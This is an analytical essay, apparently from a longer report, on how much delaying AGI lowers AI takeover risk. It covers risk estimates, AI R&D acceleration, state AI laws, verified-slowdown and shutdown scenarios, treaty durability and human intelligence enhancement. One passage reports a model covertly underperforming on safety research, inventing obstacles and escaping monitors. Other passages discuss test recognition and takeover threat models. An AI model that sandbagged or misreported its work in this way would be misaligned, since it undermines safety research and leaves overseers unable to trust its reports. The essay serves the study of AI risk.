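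The plan depends on the safeguards holding until the pause begins. As an exception, a company with an unusually long lead can stop earlier as well. Another exception is a company whose security is so poor that foreign rivals advance mainly by stealing its models. It loses almost none of its lead by slowing down early, because the rivals slow down too. Even so, according to the roadmap, a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome of following the plan, because a lead of a few months is so short.

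### Guesses in percentage points

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) ties the risk of an AI takeover to the amount of political will to prevent one. Plan A needs strong international cooperation and gives safety researchers about ten years. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years. In Plan C, the leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months. In Plan D, there is almost no lead time, and a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power. In Plan E, hardly anybody makes an effort. Greenblatt puts the risk of takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E.

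Dividing the 68-point difference by ten years gives 6.8 points a year, but this overstates the effect of delay. Plan A also has far more money, staff and cooperation than Plan E, and some of those would lower the risk even if AGI arrived on the same date. If, for illustration, effort and time each cut the risk by the same factor, effort lowers it from 75 to 23 percent, and ten years of delay then lower it from 23 to 7. Each extra year would lower the risk by 1.6 points on average.

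In an online debate about pausing, one participant guessed that a well-timed five-year slowdown, undertaken for safety, would roughly halve existential risk, and was open to a larger effect because so much more safety work would get done. At a constant rate, halving the risk in five years means cutting the remaining risk by about 13 percent each year.

An alignment researcher sketched a plan for building transformative AI within ten years and later put the chance of takeover under that plan at 10 to 20 percent. He thought people should perhaps aim for about 1 percent instead, mainly by automating research over a decade rather than a single year and by demanding much better evidence of safety. Going from 15 percent to 1 percent over nine extra years is also a drop of about 1.6 percentage points a year, though again not all of the drop comes from the extra time.

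The table converts some of these guesses into percentage points, assuming in every row but the last that each year removes the same share of the remaining risk.

| Guess | Fall in risk | Average per year | First year | Last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, half the reduction credited to time | 23% to 7% in 10 years | 1.6 points | 2.6 points | 0.9 points |
| Halving in five years, from 50% | 50% to 25% | 5 points | 6.5 points | 3.7 points |
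| Halving in five years, from 10% | 10% to 5% | 1 point | 1.3 points | 0.7 points |
| McAleese's straight line | 50% to 0% in 50 years | 1 point | 1 point | 1 point |

For someone who initially puts the risk from AGI at 10 percent, the fifth year of the slowdown lowers that risk by about three quarters of a percentage point. This is roughly enough to offset a year's deaths if AGI would have prevented them all. A sixth year would lower the risk by too little to offset another year's deaths.

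Whether each extra year reduces risk less than the one before depends on what kind of problem alignment is. Suppose the risk stays at 50 percent until someone has a crucial idea that removes it. If the idea has the same chance of arriving in any year that begins without it, the expected risk falls by a constant percentage each year, so later years remove less and less. If the idea is certain to arrive within 50 years and equally likely to arrive at any time in that period, each year removes one percentage point, and McAleese's straight line is correct. If researchers know that the work will take about 20 years and that only a complete solution helps, nearly all the benefit comes in the last few years, and the first 15 add almost nothing.

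Greenblatt recommends concentrating on Plans C and D, where the lead is a few months at most. This fits the view that the early steps do a lot of good, but it also reflects how likely each plan is. In a separate debate between supporters of a complete shutdown and supporters of a slower, supervised build-up, one participant said he and his colleagues were trying to survey respected thinkers on how the chance of success varies with years of lead time. He expected a substantial gain from moving from no lead to years or decades. Such a survey would still collect opinions, but it would show whether experts agree on how much each additional year helps.

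### A year now and a year later

The faster AI develops, the less time there is for safety research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside look at the pace of development. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and talking to its staff. They found that benchmark scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* They were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speedup, and attributed most of it to AI.

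The estimate is rough. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if other companies' models are included (Ben Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the redactions in a statement, saying that publishing the details might show competitors how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). One sceptic complained that the assessment "is missing too much" (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026).

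Suppose the acceleration is in fact 1.9 and AGI was five years away at the old pace. At the new pace it is 2.6 years away. If safety research gets no help from AI and keeps removing 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, it removes 24 percent of the risk before AGI arrives instead of 41 percent. If AI speeds up safety research by the same factor, the research still removes 41 percent. Without that help, it removes 38 percent at the lowest estimate of the acceleration, 1.1, and 17 percent at the highest, 2.9.

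Without AI help, a one-year pause just before AGI would raise the reduction from 24 to 32 percent. If AI tripled the productivity of safety research during that year, the reduction would reach 45 percent, which more than makes up for the loss from the acceleration. A one-year pause today would achieve less because AI assistants are weaker, which is why the advice is to save the delay for the end.

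AI may not triple the productivity of safety research. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic employees with access to the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, but the models were improving only about twice as fast. Employees may overrate their own productivity, and faster workers still have to wait for experiments and computing power. If safety research has similar limits, the multiplier may be closer to 2 than 12. A multiplier of 1.9 would raise the yearly reduction from 10 to 18 percent, which would be useful but not a burst of progress.

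AI may also speed up safety research less than capabilities research. METR measured the acceleration on well-specified tasks, where a computer can often check the answer. Much alignment research consists of open-ended arguments about what a future system would do, and a wrong answer can look convincing. If AI doubles the speed of capabilities work but doesn't speed up this kind of alignment research, then without a pause, safety will advance less for each step in capability than it used to.

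Saving the delay for the end risks missing the moment, because people have to recognize when they have reached the threshold for stopping. With progress at nearly twice its old pace, a company that reacts six months late has let through what used to take almost a year. Forecasts haven't kept up well. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

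Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said that some of the evidence, taken naively, implies extreme superintelligence within a year. If that reading is right, there are hardly any early years left to compare with late ones. Mother Jones adds that most people in AI safety still expect the most extreme risks to be a few years away rather than a few months.

### What current models reveal about the rate

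If risk fell from one generation of models to the next, that would be some evidence that alignment is getting easier. But in August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that misalignment poses in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", although it thought the evidence might still support the earlier rating. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that dangerous abilities or tendencies could change suddenly as models grow.

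Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, checked that assessment for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Still, its finding means that the low risk of today's models is weak evidence about the safety-progress rate, because safety that comes from a lack of ability disappears as models become more capable.

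A finding from OpenAI bears directly on AI labour. Its researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra was abandoning working solutions to safety tasks and reporting obstacles that didn't exist or that it had created itself. They then gave it matched coding tasks, described as either safety or capabilities research. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's result that the model completed about 10 percent of the graded items under the safety description and about 16 percent under the capabilities description. Telling it to be careful widened the gap by half. Developers often check for misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but here that reasoning seldom contained an obvious decision to do worse, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment.

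An OpenAI researcher saw no evidence that the model was pursuing a strategy. He thought a simpler explanation was that it found the tasks ethically dubious but didn't want to refuse openly. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, hadn't behaved this way. This is a long way from deliberate sabotage by a schemer, but the damage to a plan that relies on AI labour is similar whatever the motive. Suppose AI would triple the output of safety research, with two of the three units coming from the AI. If the AI delivers only ten sixteenths of its share, the multiplier drops from 3 to 2.25, and a year's work removes 21 percent of the risk instead of 27. The loss could be much worse if the poor work is also misleading, because people may trust a system they should have kept tightly controlled.

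These findings suggest that alignment research progresses slowly while capabilities development continues, but the rate could be different during a pause. Researchers at a frontier company now have to repair their methods for each new model, and some of the repairs fail on the next one. Pausing capabilities development would let them work on one generation of models until they understood it. If most of today's difficulty comes from the models constantly changing, a year's pause might achieve far more than the last year of rapid development did. The benefit would last only to the extent that the methods still worked once development resumed, and no company has stayed on one frontier model for a year to test this.

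### How hard is alignment?

Much of the disagreement about the value of extra time comes from disagreement about how hard alignment is. Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, once drew the possible difficulty of AI safety as a scale with five labels: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. Apollo is the programme that put people on the Moon, and P versus NP is a famous open question in theoretical computer science.

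One attempt to quantify the scale used AI models to estimate the effort behind each label. Making steam engines reasonably safe took perhaps 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries. Rocketry up to the end of the Apollo programme took about 3.5 million person-years. People have put somewhere between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years into AI safety since 2001, with a middle estimate of 10,000. These figures are very rough, and the one for AI safety depends mostly on who counts as a safety researcher.

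They still give a rough sense of what a year might be worth. With 3,000 full-time researchers, again an illustrative figure, and 10,000 person-years of work already done, the field could finish in about two to seven years if alignment is as hard as steam engine safety. A delay of that length would then be extremely valuable. If alignment is as hard as Apollo, a year covers less than a thousandth of the work, so the delay would have to last for generations unless the field grew enormously or AI did most of the labour. The person who made the comparison put alignment between the two, perhaps 10 to 20 percent done. If it is as hard as P versus NP, person-years are the wrong unit, because progress depends on an idea that may come to a few specialists or to nobody.

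People near the hard end of the scale doubt that a few years would matter. Their main argument is that researchers can safely study only systems that couldn't take over if they tried. Sooner or later somebody will build one that could, and the methods will have to work on it the first time. Years of success with weaker systems might therefore make researchers confident without making that system safe. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt, responded to OpenAI's finding by saying that surprises like this show developers have "no idea what's going on in there".

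Soares concludes that developers should stop, and others who share his pessimism want a pause lasting decades. For them, a one-year delay achieves little in itself, and a small chance of a very long halt is worth far more than the same expected number of years gained through short delays. Optimists about research answer that the gap may be narrower than it looks, since tests that closely track the real danger should teach researchers something about a system on the far side of the gap. Results from current models can't settle this because no current model has crossed the gap.

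The pessimistic view also raises the question of whether to keep doing technical work at all. *on restraining ai development for the sake of safety* supports a large effort to restrain AI but disagrees with some advocates who would largely abandon alignment research in favor of it. It argues that learning to make AI systems safe is worth serious effort even if alignment is difficult, especially for the systems that will do alignment research themselves. That seems right, because a delay helps alignment only in proportion to what researchers do with it, so a halt without research would leave the risk unchanged.

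At the other end, optimists think alignment is going fairly well. Around 2015, many in the field expected it to be hard to build an AI that follows human values. Today's language models mostly do what their users mean, and optimists count that as evidence for their view. Pessimists reply that they always expected an AI to understand what people want, and doubted only that it would care. Optimists answer that the models also act on what people want. In the debate that produced the five-year estimate, another participant doubted that even a long and well-timed delay would reduce existential risk by more than a tiny amount. If the risk starts at only 1 percent, halving it over five years of delay lowers it by 0.1 percentage points a year, well below what would make up for the deaths that an earlier AGI might have prevented.

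The economist Daron Acemoglu gives a different reason to doubt that a lack of time is the problem. In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, 2026), he sees no compelling evidence that models will escape human control if companies train and monitor them better. He blames the recent hacking incidents on training that teaches models to cheat by relentlessly rewarding narrow measures such as user approval, completed tasks and benchmark scores. He would simplify those measures and build systems for particular fields instead of racing towards AGI. If he is right, a pause would achieve very little if companies then went back to the same training, while better training could help without any pause. But companies can train bad behaviour into a model unintentionally, as OpenAI did with one that quietly neglects safety research. Redesigning the training also takes time, and companies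 that fear falling behind have little reason to spend it.

A third group of doubters accepts that alignment is hard and that research helps, but thinks research on weak systems soon stops producing useful results. They think a pause now would waste time that would be worth several times as much later. The strength of their case depends on whether AI will reach a stage where it can do the hard parts of safety research and people can still control it. Supporters of a supervised build-up think such a stage plausibly exists and want to reach it. Supporters of a shutdown think an AI capable of that work would already be too dangerous to trust with it, so they expect no such valuable year later and want to stop earlier.

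Another reason not to leave everything to the end is that the tests and experimental set-ups have to be built first. According to the roadmap, building them will probably be a substantial part of the difficulty, perhaps most of it. Researchers can begin that work on today's models. A company that waits until a three-month pause begins may spend the whole pause building tests instead of using them.

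## What extra time adds to law and institutions

A method for making AI safe works only if every developer capable of building AGI uses it, including those that would rather not pay for it. That requires laws that set out what developers must do and auditors who can check whether they do it. It also requires some way for rival governments to see what each other's data centres are doing, and enough security to stop thieves from copying a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

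### How fast rules arrive

California's SB 53 took about twelve months from its introduction in January 2025 to taking effect in January 2026, with the governor signing it in September. That somewhat understates the time needed, because the governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, and counting from that bill's introduction the process took 23 months. New York's RAISE Act will take 22 months. It was introduced in March 2025 and signed that December, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, but the audits don't begin until 2028, about a year and a half after the governor signed it.

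The table shows what would be in place on different dates. The details for California and New York come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

| If AGI arrives at the end of | State rules in force by then |
|---|---|
| 2026 | California: published safety frameworks, whistleblower protections, incident reports within 15 days |
| 2027 | Also New York's 72-hour incident reports and the Illinois law, without audits |
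| 2028 | Also the first year of independent audits in Illinois |
| 2029 | Also a second year of audits |

A delay from the end of 2026 to the end of 2027 would bring more disclosure and faster reports. A delay from 2027 to 2028 would bring the first compulsory outside audits, and one more year would give auditors a chance to correct mistakes from the first round. Congress could still disrupt this timetable by passing a pending bill that would override some state laws. LawAI, which studies AI law, opposes the bill in its current form and wants it to override fewer of them.

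A law can also be in force for years before it works. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which four years later still had no settled definition of the incidents companies must report. It also examines a proposed federal framework under which a government agency would test models before release. The agency couldn't block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline, so the requirement's strength would depend on the agency's staffing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* likewise finds that states and countries still disagree on key definitions. Penalties are small too. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the companies the law covers, those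 with more than $500 million a year.

An annual audit may be too slow for a technology that changes every few months. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project, proposes giving outside assessors the same access as employees and having them estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe. The government would then cap each company's risk, for example at about 1 percent a month. Three companies that stayed just within the cap for a year and a half would together run a risk of 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42 percent. The group contrasts this with US aviation rules, which allow one chance in a billion of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Its cap is so loose because, in its illustrative example, going at full speed carries a 75 percent risk. No auditor has yet shown it can measure such a risk reliably.

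The same proposal argues that the US government could already use a cruder tool, ordering companies to stop improving their most capable models, with almost no preparation. Extra years would mainly help the government build more precise tools that let safe work continue.

### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for using a longer delay is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In this scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but a verified deal between the United States and China moves it to 2040. Greenblatt is one of the six authors, and Plan A is again the most cooperative option, as in his earlier scheme. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that delay "gives society more time to prepare". The scenario is a recommendation rather than a forecast. The authors individually put the chance of it happening at 3 to 15 percent,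 according to Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*

In Hamamoto's account, the United States proposes the deal in 2029. Companies that own many chips and their suppliers declare what they have bought and sold, each side sends inspectors to the other's data centres, and all new training stops. Existing models keep running, but both sides install devices that can detect new training. By the end of the year, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of AI computing power. Development resumes in 2030, with nearly all research public, and AI reaches the level of top human experts in 2035. Development then pauses again while these AIs help to solve alignment. If alignment is still unsolved in 2040, the pause can continue.

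Public research makes auditing easier and security harder. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of the scenario, estimates that secret projects could use about 38 percent of all progress if research were fully public, compared with 7 percent if developers guarded it closely. But the wider world would see 90 percent of the information that matters for safety decisions if research were public, and none if it were closely guarded. Plan A allows the leaks and focuses security on the model weights and some of the data.

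Verification is probably the weakest part of the timetable. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, says the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, notes that, by the project's own assessment, core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring either has not started or is not on track. Yet the scenario goes from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. One extra year before AGI could therefore determine whether monitoring devices exist when leaders want them, but it would hardly be enough to install them everywhere.

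Friedman's deeper objection is that monitoring can reveal a violation but can't give a government a reason to stay in the deal. China would get access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which the US government would find hardest to accept. Friedman would start with narrow obligations and limited inspections and add more as these prove effective. That approach needs many years, arguably more than Plan A allows.

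In the scenario, only 8 percent of Americans still have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who interviewed Kokotajlo. Legislatures would have to deal with that while learning to regulate AI. The hope is that AI advisers and forecasting tools would help them.

### A full stop

The scenario also describes Plan S, a shutdown that halts progress at the frontier for at least a few years, and perhaps indefinitely, while people keep using existing models. The scenario treats this plan sympathetically and says it might even be better than Plan A. Regulators would have an easier job under Plan S because they would only have to enforce a simple ban on more capable models, whereas under Plan A they have to decide repeatedly whether the next step is safe.

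Proponents of Plan A prefer it to Plan S mainly because they expect agreements to decay. Astral Codex Ten gives two examples. The START treaties on nuclear arms lasted a few decades, until Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. If the race resumes after three years, researchers will have learned more under Plan A than under Plan S, because they will have spent that time studying and using better AI. However, Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that the computing power built up under Plan A would make the new race faster.

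Friedman cites the project's estimate that the deal has a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Suppose for simplicity that the chance is 50 percent and the risk is the same every year. The yearly rate of decay is then λ = ln 2 / 10, or about 0.069, and a deal intended to last *T* years holds on average for

$$\frac{1 - e^{-\lambda T}}{\lambda}$$

years. That is 7.2 years for a ten-year deal, 12.6 for a thirty-year deal and 14 for a fifty-year deal. A plan that needs thirty uninterrupted years has a one-in-eight chance of getting them.

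The risk of the deal failing may not be constant, however. One author puts it at 35 to 40 percent in the first five years. Given the ten-year figure, a deal that survives those years would have only a 13 to 20 percent chance of failing in the next five. The argument against waiting would then weaken once the deal had survived its early years. The estimated risk also depends on the choice of precedents. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, has been in force since 1970, although North Korea left it.

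Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue for a longer halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Their proposed agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10²². Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

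The proposed halt would also ban research into more capable general AI. Each year, better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third of what it was the year before. After ten years at that pace, a dangerous training run would need about 1/59,000 as much computation, and inspectors might have to monitor ordinary computers. A halt that restricts only chips therefore gets harder to verify the longer it lasts.

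The MIRI researchers think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. Even if alignment proved easy, governments would need years to prepare for misuse, mass unemployment and concentrated power. The researchers therefore want to plan for a pause lasting decades, which leaders could still end early. Possible conditions for ending it include years of success in alignment research, broad agreement that the field's methods work on superintelligence, and a cautious, globally monitored project to build it.

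These conditions protect against a hasty restart, but they don't make the treaty last longer. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders might one day have to choose between the risks of a secret project and those of abandoning the agreement. But like other supporters of a shutdown, they doubt that people could trust early AGIs with alignment research. They add that once dangerous models exist, inspectors have to check how people run them as well as how they train new ones, which is much more intrusive.

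The choice between the two plans depends mostly on how long a deal would hold and whether people could safely control expert-level AI. But both plans start with nearly the same steps, which require governments to locate the chips, exchange inspectors and stop new training. Developing ways to do this is useful whichever plan is chosen.

### Later or slower?

Institutions may respond more to alarming events than to the passing of time. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* observes that the US government's reaction to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, would have sounded fantastical a few months earlier. It compares this to the pandemic, when lockdowns and trillions of dollars in payments quickly became normal policy. In 2026, the Center for American Progress argued that faster AI development and recent incidents of rogue AI had made it urgent to talk with China about the pace of development.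 The Institute for Progress recommended using the same talks to prepare verification measures. Without alarming events, an extra year might have produced none of these responses.

How much extra time helps lawmakers depends on whether AGI arrives later or takeoff is slower. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating its own development to far exceeding human ability. Suppose a government acts only when it sees AI fully automate coding, and then needs *L* years to bring a law into force. If an AI capable of taking over arrives *G* years after that warning, the law is in force for *G* − *L* years beforehand, or not at all if *L* is larger. Delaying both the warning and that AI by a year leaves *G* unchanged, so the law is in force for no longer. If *G* is already larger than *L*, a slower takeoff that adds a year to *G* means the law is in force for an extra year before that AI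 arrives.

The next table applies this to estimates that Hamamoto reports from Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2040. Plan C+ relies on domestic regulation, and this version of Plan B relies on physical sabotage of China's AI programme. The two middle columns use California's 12 months and New York's 22 months.

| Plan | Length of takeoff | Law in force, California's pace | Law in force, New York's pace | Chance of avoiding AI takeover |
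|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, race | 1 year | none | none | 25% |
| C+, domestic regulation | 1.5 years | 6 months | none | 45% |
| B, sabotage | 3 years | 2 years | 14 months | 50% |
| A, verified slowdown | 6 years | 5 years | 4 years 2 months | 72% |

Lifland says he is not at all confident in the precise numbers, and the plans differ in more than speed. Plan B has twice as long a takeoff as Plan C+ but does only five points better. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* makes a similar point by comparing two ways of using ten years. It estimates the chance of a great future at 20 percent with no slowdown, 50 percent with a slowdown enforced only by strict limits on computing power, and 95 percent with a well-run Plan A. These are an advocate's guesses, but in them more of the gain comes from how well the decade is used than from its length.

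The simple model undervalues calendar time, though. The Illinois audits have a fixed starting date, and engineers can work on verification devices without waiting for another scare. The warning may also have come already. If governments began to react in 2026, a later AGI gives them longer to finish. Governments are also limited by the number of qualified people. In the discussion of Plan A, one critic argued that a government agency can't easily more than double in size each year, so an agency with 50 specialists needs two years to reach 200, however alarmed its government is.

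Policies differ in when they provide extra time. The AI Futures Project calculates that if companies could spend only a fixed share of their computing power on research, most of the extra time would come while AI was still relatively weak. Like Bostrom, it would prefer to have that time when AI is more capable. One of its proposals would let companies use only models that are at least nine months old for AI research, which would slow a fast takeoff considerably while hardly affecting a slow one.

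## Waiting for human intelligence enhancement

A halt of several decades would give children born after it began time to grow up and work on alignment. Genetic technology might have made many of them far more intelligent than today's researchers. If alignment is too hard for anybody now alive, this may be the most valuable use of a delay, though it would also require the longest delay.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares argue for waiting until human intelligence can be enhanced in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think that alignment is solvable in principle, but that people are too easily convinced they have solved a hard problem when they haven't, as alchemists were about making gold. People usually learn of such mistakes from failed experiments, but they couldn't if the first failed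 superintelligence killed everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people somewhat smarter than Einstein or John von Neumann would notice their own rationalisations and expect a plan to succeed only when it would. Such people would also have ordinary human brains and emotions, which would make them easier to trust with the problem than an AI.

The two authors are unsure this would work and want other options explored too, but they are firm that AI companies have to stop first. Even enhanced researchers would need years or decades. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* compares racing unrestrained AI to building cyborg horses in 1908 to compete with the Model T.

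Their hope also depends on intelligence bringing good judgement. In an online discussion of enhancement, one participant pointed out that millions of people already have an IQ above 145 and that almost none of them work on AI risk. This suggests that most enhanced people would also choose other work, though it is little evidence of what a few thousand of them could do if they chose the problem.

### Routes to enhancement

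Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former alignment researcher at MIRI, now runs the Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes enhancement through genetics. His *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) sets the goal of having many people whose intelligence is seven standard deviations above the average, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach under a normal distribution. Elsewhere he accepts a smaller goal, a gain of 30 to 50 IQ points.

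Embryo selection is the only genetic route already in use. Companies score IVF embryos for genetic risk of disease, and parents can choose among them. The same technique can rank embryos by expected intelligence, but the gain is small because a couple has only a few to choose from. Benson-Tilsen cites a genetic score that explains about 12 percent of the variation in IQ. Picking the highest-scoring of ten embryos would add about six IQ points at most, and probably fewer, because such scores predict differences between siblings less well than between unrelated people.

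Germline engineering could achieve much more by changing or choosing the DNA before an embryo exists. Researchers might edit stem cells, assemble a genome from the best available chromosomes, or run many rounds of selection on cells in a dish. Benson-Tilsen calculates that selecting for a genetic score ten standard deviations above average would raise IQ by about 50 points, since the score's correlation with IQ is at least one third. The main obstacle is epigenetics, the chemical marks on DNA that control which genes are active. Researchers don't fully understand how to give a laboratory-made cell the marks it needs to grow into a healthy baby. In April 2026, his *SFF's HSEE grant round* (2026) still listed this problem first among research areas.

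Guesses about the remaining time differ widely. In the discussion of his *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), Benson-Tilsen thought that $200 million to $1 billion might make strong germline methods technically possible within five or ten years. Another participant guessed about 50 years, since doctors would want to see one lightly modified generation reach adulthood in good health before attempting anything stronger. After that, the enhanced children would still need 15 to 20 years to grow up, which AI can't shorten even if it speeds up the laboratory work.

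Enhancing adults would avoid that wait, but nobody has a method likely to produce a large gain. Editing genes in an adult brain means getting the editing tools into huge numbers of cells without damaging their DNA, and many of the relevant genes have their effect in childhood. Benson-Tilsen optimistically puts the maximum gain at two or three standard deviations. One of the people behind a well-known proposal for adult editing said in 2026 that the proposal had been far too optimistic and needed major breakthroughs.

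According to the overview, current brain implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, while a large effect on problem-solving would probably take more than a million, and today's electrodes kill more neurons than they record. Testing any adult method is also slow, because researchers may have to wait a year to learn whether one volunteer has become better at hard problems. Benson-Tilsen therefore expects adult enhancement to take decades too, unless somebody funds it on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

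Brain emulation would copy a scanned brain into software, which could then run faster than the original and in many copies. Neuroscientists know something about what happens in a neuron within a second, but very little about the slower changes that thinking also depends on. A reader of the overview cited the prediction site Manifold, where traders put the chance of emulation by 2039 at 48 percent. Another replied that such markets are weak evidence about distant events, because traders prefer bets that pay out soon. Emulation is also an awkward reason to delay AGI, since a partly successful emulation might be a dangerous step towards it.

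### Benson-Tilsen's model

In *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022), Benson-Tilsen asks how much it helps to start a plan that would prevent an AI catastrophe a few years earlier. Let *f*ₓ(*t*) be the probability density for the plan taking *t* years once it starts, and let *F*(*u*) be the probability that AGI has ruined the world by year *u*. Starting in year *s*₁ instead of year *s*₂ then lowers the probability of ruin by

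$$\int_0^\infty f_X(t)\,\bigl[F(t+s_2)-F(t+s_1)\bigr]\,dt.$$

The term in brackets is the chance that AGI arrives after the early plan would have finished but before the late one. The integral averages this chance over how long the plan might take.

His main example is a plan to create enhanced people who then solve alignment. The plan starts when an enhancement method becomes available. It can't succeed in the first 20 years, and after that the research has to pass through ten stages in sequence, each lasting two years on average. The whole plan takes 40 years on average and has a 93 percent chance of finishing within 50. Meanwhile, there is a 5 percent chance each year that AGI arrives, which he assumes is certain to be catastrophic unless the plan has finished. He also assumes that work on the plan doesn't affect when AGI arrives.

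With a constant yearly risk, the integral reduces to simple multiplication. The chance of getting through 20 years without AGI is 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent. Each research stage has a 91 percent chance of finishing before AGI arrives, so all ten have a 38 percent chance. If the method becomes available in *s* years, the chance that the plan finishes in time is therefore

$$P(s) \approx 0.36 \times 0.38 \times 0.95^{s} \approx 0.135 \times 0.95^{s}.$$

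That is 10.4 percent if the method is five years away and 8.1 percent if it is ten years away. The difference is Benson-Tilsen's result, a fall of 2.3 percentage points in the probability of ruin. He gets a fall of 4.2 points for starting in 5 years instead of 15, 1.8 points for 10 instead of 15, and 3.2 points for 10 instead of 20. If the yearly risk is 3 percent, starting in 10 years instead of 15 lowers the probability of ruin by 3.1 points.

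In *New cause area* (2026), he later called some of the background assumptions "rather questionable". The assumption that AGI is certain to cause a catastrophe affects the size of the results most. If the chance were only 10 percent, all the results would be a tenth as large.

### What a delay adds

Postponing AGI has the same effect in this formula as starting the plan sooner. If AGI is delayed by *n* years, *F*(*u*) becomes *F*(*u* − *n*). For a plan that starts in year *s*, the term is then *F*(*t* + *s* − *n*), as if the plan had started *n* years earlier. Benson-Tilsen makes the same point in words in *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026).

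The next table applies this to a method that becomes available in ten years, assuming that research on enhancement continues during the delay.

| Certain delay of AGI | Chance that the plan finishes in time | Average gain per year of delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1% | – |
| 1 year | 8.5% | 0.4 points |
| 10 years | 13.5% | 0.5 points |
| 20 years | 22.5% | 0.7 points |
| 30 years | 38% | 1.0 points |
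| 50 years | 90% | 1.6 points |

A one-year delay gains little because AGI would probably still arrive long before the plan finished. For someone who puts the risk from AGI at 10 percent, the gain is 0.04 percentage points, compared with about one point from ordinary alignment research in the more hopeful guesses above. Long delays are worth more per year because they last into the period when enhanced researchers would be finishing their work. Counting only the benefit from enhancement, a one-in-fifty chance of a fifty-year delay is worth nearly four times as much as a certain one-year delay.

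A short delay would be more valuable if enhancement were closer. If enhanced adults could begin the ten stages today, one more year of delay would add 2.0 points. If they had already finished five stages, it would add 3.2 points.

Hardly any of the proposed pauses would last long enough for enhanced children to grow up. A ten-year slowdown like Plan A would end before the first of them were adults, even if the enhancement method already existed when the slowdown began. If a treaty has a 50 percent chance of collapsing in each decade, its chance of lasting 40 years is one in sixteen. Waits of that length are also longer than those in Bostrom's person-affecting models.

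### If AGI comes too soon

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* warned in 2022 that the first enhanced researchers would probably come too late if AI progressed quickly. The model supports this. With the method ten years away, the plan has an 8.1 percent chance of finishing in time if the yearly risk is 5 percent, and a 0.6 percent chance if it is 10 percent. If the yearly risk is 20 percent, the chance is about 3 in 100,000, and a year's delay adds almost nothing to it.

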